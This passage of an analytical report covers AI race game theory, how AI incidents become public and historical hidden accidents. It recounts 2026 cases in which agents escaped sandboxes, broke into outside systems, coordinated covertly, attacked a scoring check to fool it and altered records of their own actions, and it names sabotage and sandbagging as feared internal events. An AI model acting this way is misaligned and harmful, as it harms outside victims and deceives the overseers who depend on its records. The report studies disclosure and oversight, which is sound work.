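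McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how informative the surveyed events were. They warn against putting much weight on the ratings, because the groups were tiny and probably unrepresentative, and because asking for such conditional forecasts was still new. All the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, so the survey can't separate the effects of expertise from those of prior opinion.

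One finding nevertheless counts against Elmore's hope that education will prepare people for a warning. The superforecasters had already debated AI risk at length with people who feared it. They still disagreed widely about what the events would mean, and for every event, at least one participant in each group learned little or nothing from it. Education may help people recognise a warning without making them agree on how serious it is.

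The experts' estimates in *Conditional Trees* combine two effects of a warning shot. The event can reveal that AI is more dangerous than people thought, which raises the estimated risk, and it can provoke a useful response, such as government action, which lowers it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why, given the second effect, a warning shot should raise the estimates at all. A multiplier of 1.9 could mean that the experts expected no useful response, or one too small to offset the bad news.

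The institute's researchers replied that the sample was small and that the event in question, in which AI systems shut people out of ordinary life, might be especially hard to recover from. They also pointed to a different result in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants in that study said that escalating warning shots, with many deaths or great damage, would lower their estimates, mostly because people would respond. Many of the same experts took part in both studies, so the type of event may explain the difference, although five answers are too few to rule out chance.

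The disagreement continued in a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Its forecasters differed over how likely AI was to kill a tenth of the world's population, and some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before that many people died.

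## Whether a warning slows an AI race or speeds it up

Even if a warning convinces everyone who matters, including the heads of rival companies and governments, they may keep racing because each would rather build a dangerous technology first than watch the other do it. David Tan, a finance scholar, formalizes this argument mathematically in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* and concludes that warning shots alone will not deter the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the mental work people do.

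### How the disaster cancels out

Tan's game has two identical players. Whoever deploys AGI first is the leader, and the other becomes the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the economic value of AGI.
- *I* is what the leader spends to deploy it.
- *S* is the follower's share of the value. Tan expects it to be close to zero, because the leader would dominate everyone else.
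- *π* is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
- *D* is the loss that each player suffers if the AGI is not safe.

The leader's payoff *L* and the follower's payoff *F* are then

$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

Both contain the expected disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, because a global catastrophe does not spare the player who waited. A player rushes to deploy once leading pays more than following. Setting *L* equal to *F* gives the value of AGI at which that happens. The disaster term is the same on both sides, so it drops out:

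$$V_P=\frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

However terrible the disaster, this preemption threshold stays where it is. The value at which the leader would break even does rise with *D*:

$$V_S=\frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}$$

When the value of AGI lies between the two thresholds, players deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

For example, let *S* = 0, *π* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *V* = 50, in any unit of money. After a warning, both players believe a disaster would cost each of them 300, up from 100.

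| | Before the warning (*D* = 100) | After the warning (*D* = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's payoff | 40 − 20 − 10 = 10 | 40 − 60 − 10 = −30 |
| Follower's payoff | −20 | −60 |
| Advantage of leading | 30 | 30 |
| Preemption threshold | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Break-even value | 37.5 | 87.5 |

Before the warning, deploying AGI was a reasonable bet. Afterwards, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 60, so each still wants to deploy first. Both would get zero if neither deployed, but they have no way to arrange that within the game.

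Tan treats a warning as information about *D*, but people may also learn from an accident that the technology fails more often than they thought. If *D* stays at 100 and *π* falls to 0.4, the advantage of leading shrinks from 30 to 10. At 0.2 it disappears, because an AGI that works one time in five is worth 10 on average, which only just covers the cost of deploying it. Fear of the disaster still doesn't affect the advantage.

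### Trusting yourself more than your rival

The disaster no longer cancels if a player thinks its own AGI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. With *S* = 0, the advantage of leading becomes

$$L-F=\pi_{\text{self}}V-I+D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})$$

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It grows with *D*, so a warning makes this player hurry. Suppose a company in the example puts its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 77%. Tripling *D* lowers the company's preemption threshold from 8.75 to 1.25. If it put the rival's chance at 75%, the threshold would fall below zero, and the company would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to stop the rival from deploying one.

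Two competitors can each believe they are the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in how Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, have justified competing. Yet *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) notes that all three spoke in favour of slowing down in September 2026. This fits poorly with the prediction, though a company gives up very little by publicly endorsing a slowdown.

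A warning can slow the race in Tan's model if it leads to a rule that changes the payoffs. He suggests requiring developers to deposit money with an independent custodian before deployment. Only the leader can lose the deposit, so it does not cancel out. In his equation, the leader loses it only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, and in his example the deposit would have to exceed 150 to stop deployment. His text describes a stricter rule, under which anyone who deploys without a safety certificate forfeits the deposit whether or not anything goes wrong. Under that rule, any deposit above 30 would be enough.

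Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2*D* to make the leader take full account of both players' losses. He concedes that nobody could post that much if *D* is the ruin of the world. The money has to be collected in advance, since nobody would be left to collect it after an extinction. Somebody must also be able to impose the rule on every serious competitor, because a deposit required only in the United States would not slow a Chinese developer.

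### Unequal losses and a better second place

The assumption of equal losses fits human extinction but fits Chernobyl poorly, because a limited accident often does the most harm to whoever caused it, through lawsuits, lost customers and bans. If the players in the example expected the leader to lose 300 in a disaster and the follower to lose 100, leading would be 10 worse than following, and each would wait. Fear of another medium-sized accident might therefore slow a race that fear of extinction would not. But a government that expected to suffer more from a rival's faulty AI than from its own would have an extra reason to hurry. Tan leaves unequal losses to later research.

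Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. But relaxing the assumption a little does not change much. If the follower got a quarter of the value, the preemption threshold in the example would double to 25, still well below 50. The follower's share would have to exceed 37.5% before either player preferred to wait. With an equal split, neither player would rush at any value.

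Tan proposes to raise the share through a windfall clause, a treaty that requires the winner to hand over part of its gains. But a player who expects the winner to dominate everyone will also expect the winner to be able to break the treaty.

### If both players can hold back

The most important assumption is that the two players cannot avoid the danger by both holding back. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, drops this assumption. In its game, one of two countries is still certain to develop AGI, but each can choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Getting AGI first is worth *A* and getting it second is worth *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still gets AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates,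 both lose *c*.

A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 16. If *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If a warning raises *c* to 30, a country facing a cautious rival prefers to stay cautious.

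The shared cost *c* matters here because the two countries avoid it if both are cautious. Once one country accelerates, both bear *c* whatever the other does. The cost then no longer affects the other country's choice, and its best reply is to accelerate too. The two models therefore give the same result for a race in which neither side expects the other to hold back. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way.

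An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how dangerous AI has to be for a mutual pause to hold. If losing control of AI would be nine times as bad as winning is good, neither side wants to build while the other pauses once the chance of losing control exceeds 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that builds while its rival pauses can't lose. Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

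Each side still has to be sure the other has paused. The essay quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks any such agreement would be extremely unstable because breaking out would be so tempting and easy. Tan thinks reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race, but that near the end, monitoring could show a lagging player that it was about to lose and provoke it into deploying an unsafe system.

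Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can speed up, pause and resume at any time. The risk depends on how far the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, and a disaster ends both companies' profits. The company in front can therefore lower the risk by pausing, which Tan's follower cannot do by waiting. What the companies do depends on the effective hazard *λ*, roughly the average rate of disaster in a race:

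- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), a lasting joint pause cannot hold.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both racing and restraint are stable.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless of what happens is no longer stable.

Here *α* is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of AI development. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A warning that raised both companies' estimate of the hazard from 0.2 to 0.4 would change nothing, while one that raised it to 0.6 would make restraint possible but not certain.

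A warning could also come too late to slow the race, even if everybody believed it. If AI is already far enough ahead of safety research by then, the companies keep racing, because existing models stay dangerous during a pause and the companies would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

Secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder still. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which a rival cannot see it. In the middle range of risk, a joint pause can then hold only if the delay is short enough. If safety research proceeds at half the top speed of development, a company that secretly raced for six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could respond. Outside evaluators working inside companies would shorten the delay, so they could help a pause survive even if they never discovered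 an accident.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Americans already had reason to worry, because the Soviets had tested a hydrogen bomb and, that August, an intercontinental missile. But a satellite passing overhead was harder to ignore, and a rocket that could put one into orbit might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city.

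The US government responded to the Sputnik launch by spending more on science, education and space. The National Science Foundation's appropriation rose from $40 million in fiscal 1958 to $134 million in fiscal 1959, according to the agency's own history. Within a year of the launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years. NASA's budget records show that its appropriations rose from about $330 million in fiscal 1959 to $5.1 billion in fiscal 1964.

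Sputnik didn't cause all of that. In May 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing on the Moon, weeks after the Soviets had sent the first man into space and the American-backed invasion of Cuba had failed. The alarm was also exaggerated. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", but by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles.

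Sputnik shows that a shock can speed up a race, but it does not test Tan's cancellation result. Americans learned from it that a rival was ahead, which in his model makes following look more likely without increasing *D*. An AI accident would mainly give people information about the technology, while a capability shock can also give them information about where rivals stand. Claude Mythos Preview frightened bankers, and Anthropic, its developer, argued that it showed why America and its allies must stay ahead.

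### Leaders who fear for their own lives

Some people who want AI development stopped reject the comparison with past accidents. They argue that politicians could wait for a disaster at a chemical plant or nuclear reactor because their own lives were not at stake, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill presidents along with everyone else, possibly with no smaller accident beforehand. In their view, leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat the threat of war, without needing deaths to persuade them first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the related argument that if states put survival first, racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating and the real obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust.

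Nuclear weapons are a poor example for supporters of this view, who cite them because governments understood their power before anyone had detonated one. The United States took the threat as seriously as war, and built the bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In 1946, the Americans and the Soviets both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but the Americans would give up their bombs only after international controls were working, and the Soviets wanted a ban first. The Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

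The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is better evidence that a warning can lead to restraint. Within a year of coming close to a war that could have killed them, American and Soviet leaders had set up a hotline and agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But they kept building weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 3,000 warheads to roughly 40,000 by 1986.

That kind of restraint, in which both sides build and neither fires, may not be possible with AI. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety quoted in the philosophy teacher's essay, says of AGI that "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action." Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons supports this view. In a stand-off where the side that waits survives, the follower does not incur *D*, so *D* stays in the equation. The value needed to justify a first strike in the example would then rise from 37.5 to 87.5.

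In Tan's model, a leader's own life is part of *D*, and even an enormous *D* cannot restrain a leader who is sure that the rival will build anyway. But the model assumes that certainty, so it cannot be used to predict whether real leaders would have it. If each leader knew that the other was just as frightened, each would have a reason to expect the other to stop, and mutual restraint could hold as it does in the RAND game. Fear that they kept private would not be enough. Xi Jinping has spoken publicly about losing control of AI, but Trump was still opposing global rules in November 2026.

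Self-preservation can also favour speed. A commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expects to die of old age may see fast progress in AI as the only chance of living much longer.

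## How an incident inside a developer becomes public

The race models above take it for granted that both sides have received the warning. When something alarming happens on a developer's own computers, somebody first has to get the news out. There are six main routes:

- A third party notices that the event has harmed it, and speaks up.
- The developer discloses the event voluntarily.
- An outside evaluator with access to the developer's models or records finds it.
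- The developer reports it to an authority because the law requires a report.
- An employee tells somebody.
- A journalist finds out.

If the routes are independent and *p*₁ to *p*₆ are their chances of working, the chance that at least one does is

$$P(K\mid E)=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)(1-p_4)(1-p_5)(1-p_6)$$

Suppose the chance of making the event known is 0.3 for the third party, 0.3 for voluntary disclosure and 0.1 for each of the other four routes. The probability that all six fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.32, so the event becomes known about 68% of the time, although no single route is likely to work.

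In practice the routes aren't independent, because managers control or influence most of them. Managers who decide to conceal an event won't publish an account of it or invite evaluators to examine it, and they may find a reason why the law doesn't cover it. They will probably let fewer employees see the records, which leaves fewer people who could talk to a journalist. Suppose a decision to conceal an event cuts the chances of voluntary disclosure, discovery by an evaluator and a legal report to zero, and halves the chances that an employee or a journalist reveals it.

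| Chance that the event becomes known | No decision to conceal | Decision to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| A third party might notice | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| No third party is affected | 0.54 | 0.10 |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the chance of disclosure depends on the victim once a company decides to keep quiet. If *K* is 0.10 and the other links in the chain stay at 0.6, the strategy's chance of success drops from 0.13 to about 0.02.

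A company also can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. Failing to notice one can therefore block several routes to disclosure at once, even if nobody intends to hide anything. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026.

### Two months of signs at OpenAI

In May, OpenAI was training new research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes (isolated computer environments) and intended many of them to have no contact with the internet or one another. The agents got around both restrictions and set up an improvised message board on an internal service. An internal team saw some of this in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

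A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and saw that agents were using the message board, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the service, the company opened a security incident and began repairs. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Testing resumed two days later.

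Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion, which the company had detected largely with its own AI. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

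The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to agents that had taken over part of OpenAI's research network. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible.

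OpenAI might have worked this out alone, since its own alert had started the investigation. But a victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI, which had trained the agents, knew it was involved.

OpenAI's agents were already getting round their restrictions in May and June, and some staff had seen part of this about seven weeks before Hugging Face made the attack on it public. OpenAI described the earlier activity publicly only in August, after the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI now calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

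### Six cases and their dates

Hugging Face was the best known of several cases that came to light that summer and autumn.

| Case in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role on 21 July) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent in an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Late September | Australia's prime minister |
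| Anthropic's models at three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| Meta's model, in a similar test | No published date found | Probably by late July | Before 18 September | Meta |
| OpenAI's long-running model on public GitHub | Spring or early summer | Soon afterwards | 20 July | OpenAI |

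The attack on Hugging Face became public within a week. The Australian case took about three months to become public, Anthropic's earliest case took at least three months, and Google's took three and a half to five months.

The agent in the Australian case was researching spending on medicine for an internal test. It got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance, and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Nobody at the company seems to have noticed at the time. Its security team recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of what OpenAI called "billions" of agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

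OpenAI told the agency on 10 September by emailing an address for security tips from the public. That was 84 days after the intrusion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and four weeks after OpenAI had recorded the intrusion in writing. OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

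The government was slow too. Staff checked the inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent it. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. There can be good reasons for that, since publicity may attract attackers before anyone has repaired the flaw. But a victim that knows about an incident will make it public only if it is willing to talk, and a government agency with an embarrassing security hole may not be.

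Most of these details became public because a senator requested the correspondence, which the government released in November. Parliament could find out how officials had handled the breach because it had a specific incident to ask about.

### One discovery led to others

Anthropic disclosed its cases much sooner after discovering them. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, it began searching its own security tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic told the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the public three days after that.

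The models had instructions to attack fictional targets and had been told they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a security company that runs such tests, had left them connected. One model continued after recognising that its target was real. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers, after persuading itself that everything was a simulation. A third stopped when it realised that it had reached a real company. Anthropic considers these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the models' tendency to do what their developers intend.

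Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during another of Irregular's tests. According to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google detected this in July but confirmed it only on 18 September, at least seven weeks later, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google said it had informed the companies and, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*, had notified authorities. These private notifications had not made the incident public. The Wall Street Journal's source could have been an employee, a victim or somebody at Irregular. Sabin noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Google had been one of the few AI companies yet to disclose a security lapse. Meta had already disclosed a similar incident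 involving Irregular.

These disclosures were connected. Hugging Face detected its attackers, which helped OpenAI identify its own agents. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and on 27 July Anthropic told Irregular what it had found. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular says the AI developers concerned were notified in late July, which may be how Google found out. If Hugging Face's defences had been worse, the public might never have heard about several of these cases.

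Most victims do not seem to have defences that good. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, and Services Australia learned of its breach from OpenAI's email. Of the four victims whose experience is reasonably clear, only Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. One in four is close to the 0.3 in the example above, but it is probably too high as a general estimate, because cases that neither the victim nor the developer notices are never counted.

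OpenAI's GitHub case shows that outsiders can see the result of an incident without realising that an incident has happened. The company had asked a model built to work alone for long periods to improve a method of training small language models, and to post its results only on an internal channel. The model got out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but people competing on the same problem had already seen it and used the idea, and a Claude model that another company was testing had credited the post in its own entry. Outsiders probably had no way to tell that an AI had escaped its restrictions to publish the method until OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained what had happened.

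### Investigators by invitation

Outside evaluators could in principle discover an incident that a developer has missed or concealed. At OpenAI in 2026, the evaluators arrived after the incident was public.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Three researchers spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's technical report is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

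The researchers found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out the answers they were supposed to submit, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring system would also check how they had got them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that check worked so that the agents could fool it.

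Some agents also altered the records of their own actions. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Company staff, outside evaluators and government inspectors who rely on the developer's records may all read the same transcript, so a successful alteration could mislead all of them. Hugging Face, however, had its own records, which OpenAI's agents would have had to alter separately. The alterations in July were small, and the agents were trying to deceive a scoring system rather than an investigator.

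OpenAI gave the researchers over a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back when they raised questions or found gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI excluded the earlier training incidents and its own investigation from the review, so the researchers could not examine why the signs in May and June had led to so little action. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise.

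The researchers admit in a footnote that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Any invited investigator will face this conflict, because a company may not allow another report after a harsh one, but softening the report tells the public less.

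METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with broad access that includes running the models and analysing their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has recorded 44 cases in which agents built by leading companies did things their users didn't want, escaped from tests or made up results. Evaluators with the same access as employees, which Amodei promised in September, would be more likely to see the first signs of an incident, but they would still have to recognise those signs, which some of OpenAI's staff failed to do.

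### Events that leave no victim outside

All the cases in the table reached something outside the developer, partly because the table lists AI agent intrusions, which by definition involve entering somebody else's computer. It therefore can't show how many purely internal incidents there were. But even a complete list of publicly known incidents would be skewed. Suppose companies decide to conceal ten events that affect third parties and ten that don't. With the illustrative chances above, the public would hear of about four of the first ten and one of the second ten, and would wrongly conclude that most incidents involve outsiders.

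Some of the events that people in AI safety fear most would happen entirely inside a company. A model might deceive the staff who supervise it, sabotage safety research, or perform below its ability on a test. AI systems might also take over so much of a developer's research that its next models improve several times faster than outsiders expect. None of this would show up in anyone else's computer logs. Employees might not even regard the faster progress as an incident, since it could look like success.

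The best-known case for worrying about developers' internal use of AI is *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems. The report starts from the premise that developers will use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else gets them, and it describes two main dangers. If a company uses a misaligned system to help build its successors, it may lose control of the process, with each generation passing on problems to the next. And if automated research puts one company far ahead, a few people could acquire enormous power without the public or the government noticing. Apollo wanted companies' safety policies to cover internal use and governments to receive more information about it.

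Kokotajlo made a similar argument that year in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He thought secrecy would leave AGI's safety to a small group, with too few outside scientists able to check its work, and would let that group concentrate power.

Developers have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of a new hacking ability could help criminals, and a detailed account of a new training method could help a less careful competitor. These are much stronger reasons to withhold technical details than to withhold the fact that a model deceived its supervisors, which a company could disclose in a paragraph.

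Companies sometimes disclose such incidents voluntarily, as two did in 2026. Anthropic disclosed that there were victims who hadn't noticed anything, when it could have kept quiet. OpenAI's essay of 20 July described the GitHub post and also a case in which a model evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers, which apparently harmed nobody outside the company. OpenAI said it had paused internal use of the model because of such incidents, then restored limited access with better monitoring.

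This evidence is encouraging but one-sided, because it omits the incidents that companies chose not to disclose. OpenAI published its essay once it could say it had improved its safeguards, and gave no exact dates for the incidents or the pause. Disclosing a problem after solving it is still useful, but by then people have lost the chance to object while the problem was serious.

In September, after new press reports about its agents, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September it published a framework with six incident reports. News reports quoted in the Australian correspondence said OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. Tom's Hardware reported that cases affecting a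 third party go on a "Slow Track", which would explain why the Australian breach wasn't among the six.

Under OpenAI's framework, the public might hear about an internal incident sooner than about an intrusion, which would partly offset the bias towards events with outside victims. But the framework covers "misalignment", and the developer decides what counts. Google did not regard Gemini's three intrusions as misalignment, so a similar promise from Google might not have covered them.

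## Accidents that were concealed and the reforms that waited

AI developers disclosed their intrusions quickly in 2026 by the standards of some older industries. The Soviet government waited almost 32 years to admit that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded. No one in power in Moscow admitted that a military laboratory had released anthrax until 13 years after the release, when the Soviet Union had ended.

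Hiding an accident from the public prevents anyone outside the responsible organisation from pressing for new rules, and hiding it from other operators prevents them from checking their own plants or aircraft for the same fault. Publicity may help with both problems, but operators can learn from an accident that never makes the news and fail to learn from one that nobody tried to hide.

| Event | Who knew early | Who did not know | When it became public |
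|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym waste explosion, September 1957 | Soviet weapons officials; later the CIA | Most people under the radioactive cloud; waste-site operators abroad | An exile's article in November 1976; Soviet admission in June 1989 |
| Near miss on the approach to Dulles airport, October 1974 | One airline and the airport's control tower | Crews at other airlines | After a crash on 1 December 1974 |
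| Leningrad reactor accident, November 1975 | The ministry that ran the plant | Staff at plants under another ministry | By 1992 |
| Davis-Besse valve failure, September 1977 | The plant, the reactor's manufacturer and the regulator | Operators at Three Mile Island | Never secret, but little noticed until March 1979 |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax release, April 1979 | The Soviet military and security services | The victims and their doctors | Press reports within months; Russian admission in May 1992 |

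### An explosion in the Urals

The Mayak complex in the southern Urals made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons. It kept liquid waste in tanks that needed constant cooling because radioactive decay heated the contents. The cooling failed in one tank, the liquid evaporated, and on 29 September 1957 the dry salts exploded. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell near the tank, but about a tenth drifted over farms and villages. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town, because Mayak's own town was secret and did not appear on maps.

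The authorities moved about 1,100 people out within about ten days. More than 9,000 others waited at least eight months. A regional newspaper attributed the strange glow in the sky to the northern lights. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, and none is reliable.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the disaster in New Scientist in November 1976, thinking that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority called the story rubbish. Medvedev then studied Soviet research papers on plants and animals in contaminated lakes. The papers omitted the source of the radioactivity, but the amounts, dates and species indicated a single large release in the Urals.

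Documents the CIA released in 1977 showed that it had received reports of an accident years before Medvedev's article. Critics suspected the agency of keeping quiet to protect the American nuclear industry, though intelligence agencies also keep quiet to protect their sources. A foreign government that finds out about an accident won't necessarily tell anyone. The same could happen if one government's spies learned of an accident at another country's AI developer.

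Eleven days after the explosion at Mayak, workers discovered a fire in a reactor at Windscale in north-west England. The British government couldn't hide it, because it had to stop the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full technical report, which came out only in 1988. But his government published a summary within weeks, and in 1959 Parliament passed a law that required commercial reactors to have licences and created inspectors to enforce them. The Soviet public could not demand anything similar after Mayak. Britain also had a free press and contested elections, so publicity alone does not explain its faster reform.

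Soviet scientists set up a research station on the contaminated land and studied in secret how to farm it. Some of them later advised on farming after Chernobyl. Operators abroad had much less information. The United States also stored weapons waste in tanks, at Hanford in Washington State. In November 1990, 17 months after the Soviet admission, Congress ordered the Energy Department to identify any tanks there that might release waste because of rising heat or pressure. American engineers were already worried about explosive chemicals in the tanks, so the Soviet admission was at most one reason for the law.

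### Anthrax from a military laboratory

On 2 April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the accident would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty.

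Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, found damage in the victims' chests that suggested they had inhaled the spores. The pathologists kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB. Some people fell ill as late as six weeks after the release. The authorities handed out antibiotics and vaccine, but they could have treated people sooner and more precisely if they had admitted where the spores came from and which way the wind had been blowing.

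News of this accident got out much faster than news of the one in the Urals. Émigré publications reported an outbreak within months, and the American government publicly raised it in March 1980. Western experts then argued about the meat story for more than a decade. In May 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged that the military was responsible. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died further along the same line.

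Meanwhile, the weapons programme had grown. Ken Alibek, one of its former senior officials, wrote that the military responded to the accident by moving anthrax production to Kazakhstan. Yeltsin did not order an end to the programme until April 1992. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British inspectors visit suspect sites, but they never got into the military laboratories. Negotiations to add inspections to the treaty itself collapsed in 2001.

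### Leningrad's lesson reaches Chernobyl incomplete

The first reactor at the Leningrad nuclear plant was the first RBMK-1000, the type that later failed at Chernobyl. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs what happened there on 30 November 1975, mostly from memoirs. Staff were taking one of the reactor's two turbines out of service for repair when an engineer disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. The shift wanted to restart it quickly because managers put electricity targets first.

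After a shutdown, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The operators compensated by pulling out nearly all the control rods, which broke the plant's rules. Only a small part of the core restarted, and it overheated. A fuel channel burst, and the accident damaged close to a hundred fuel assemblies. Estimates of the release range from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies, and nobody warned the local population.

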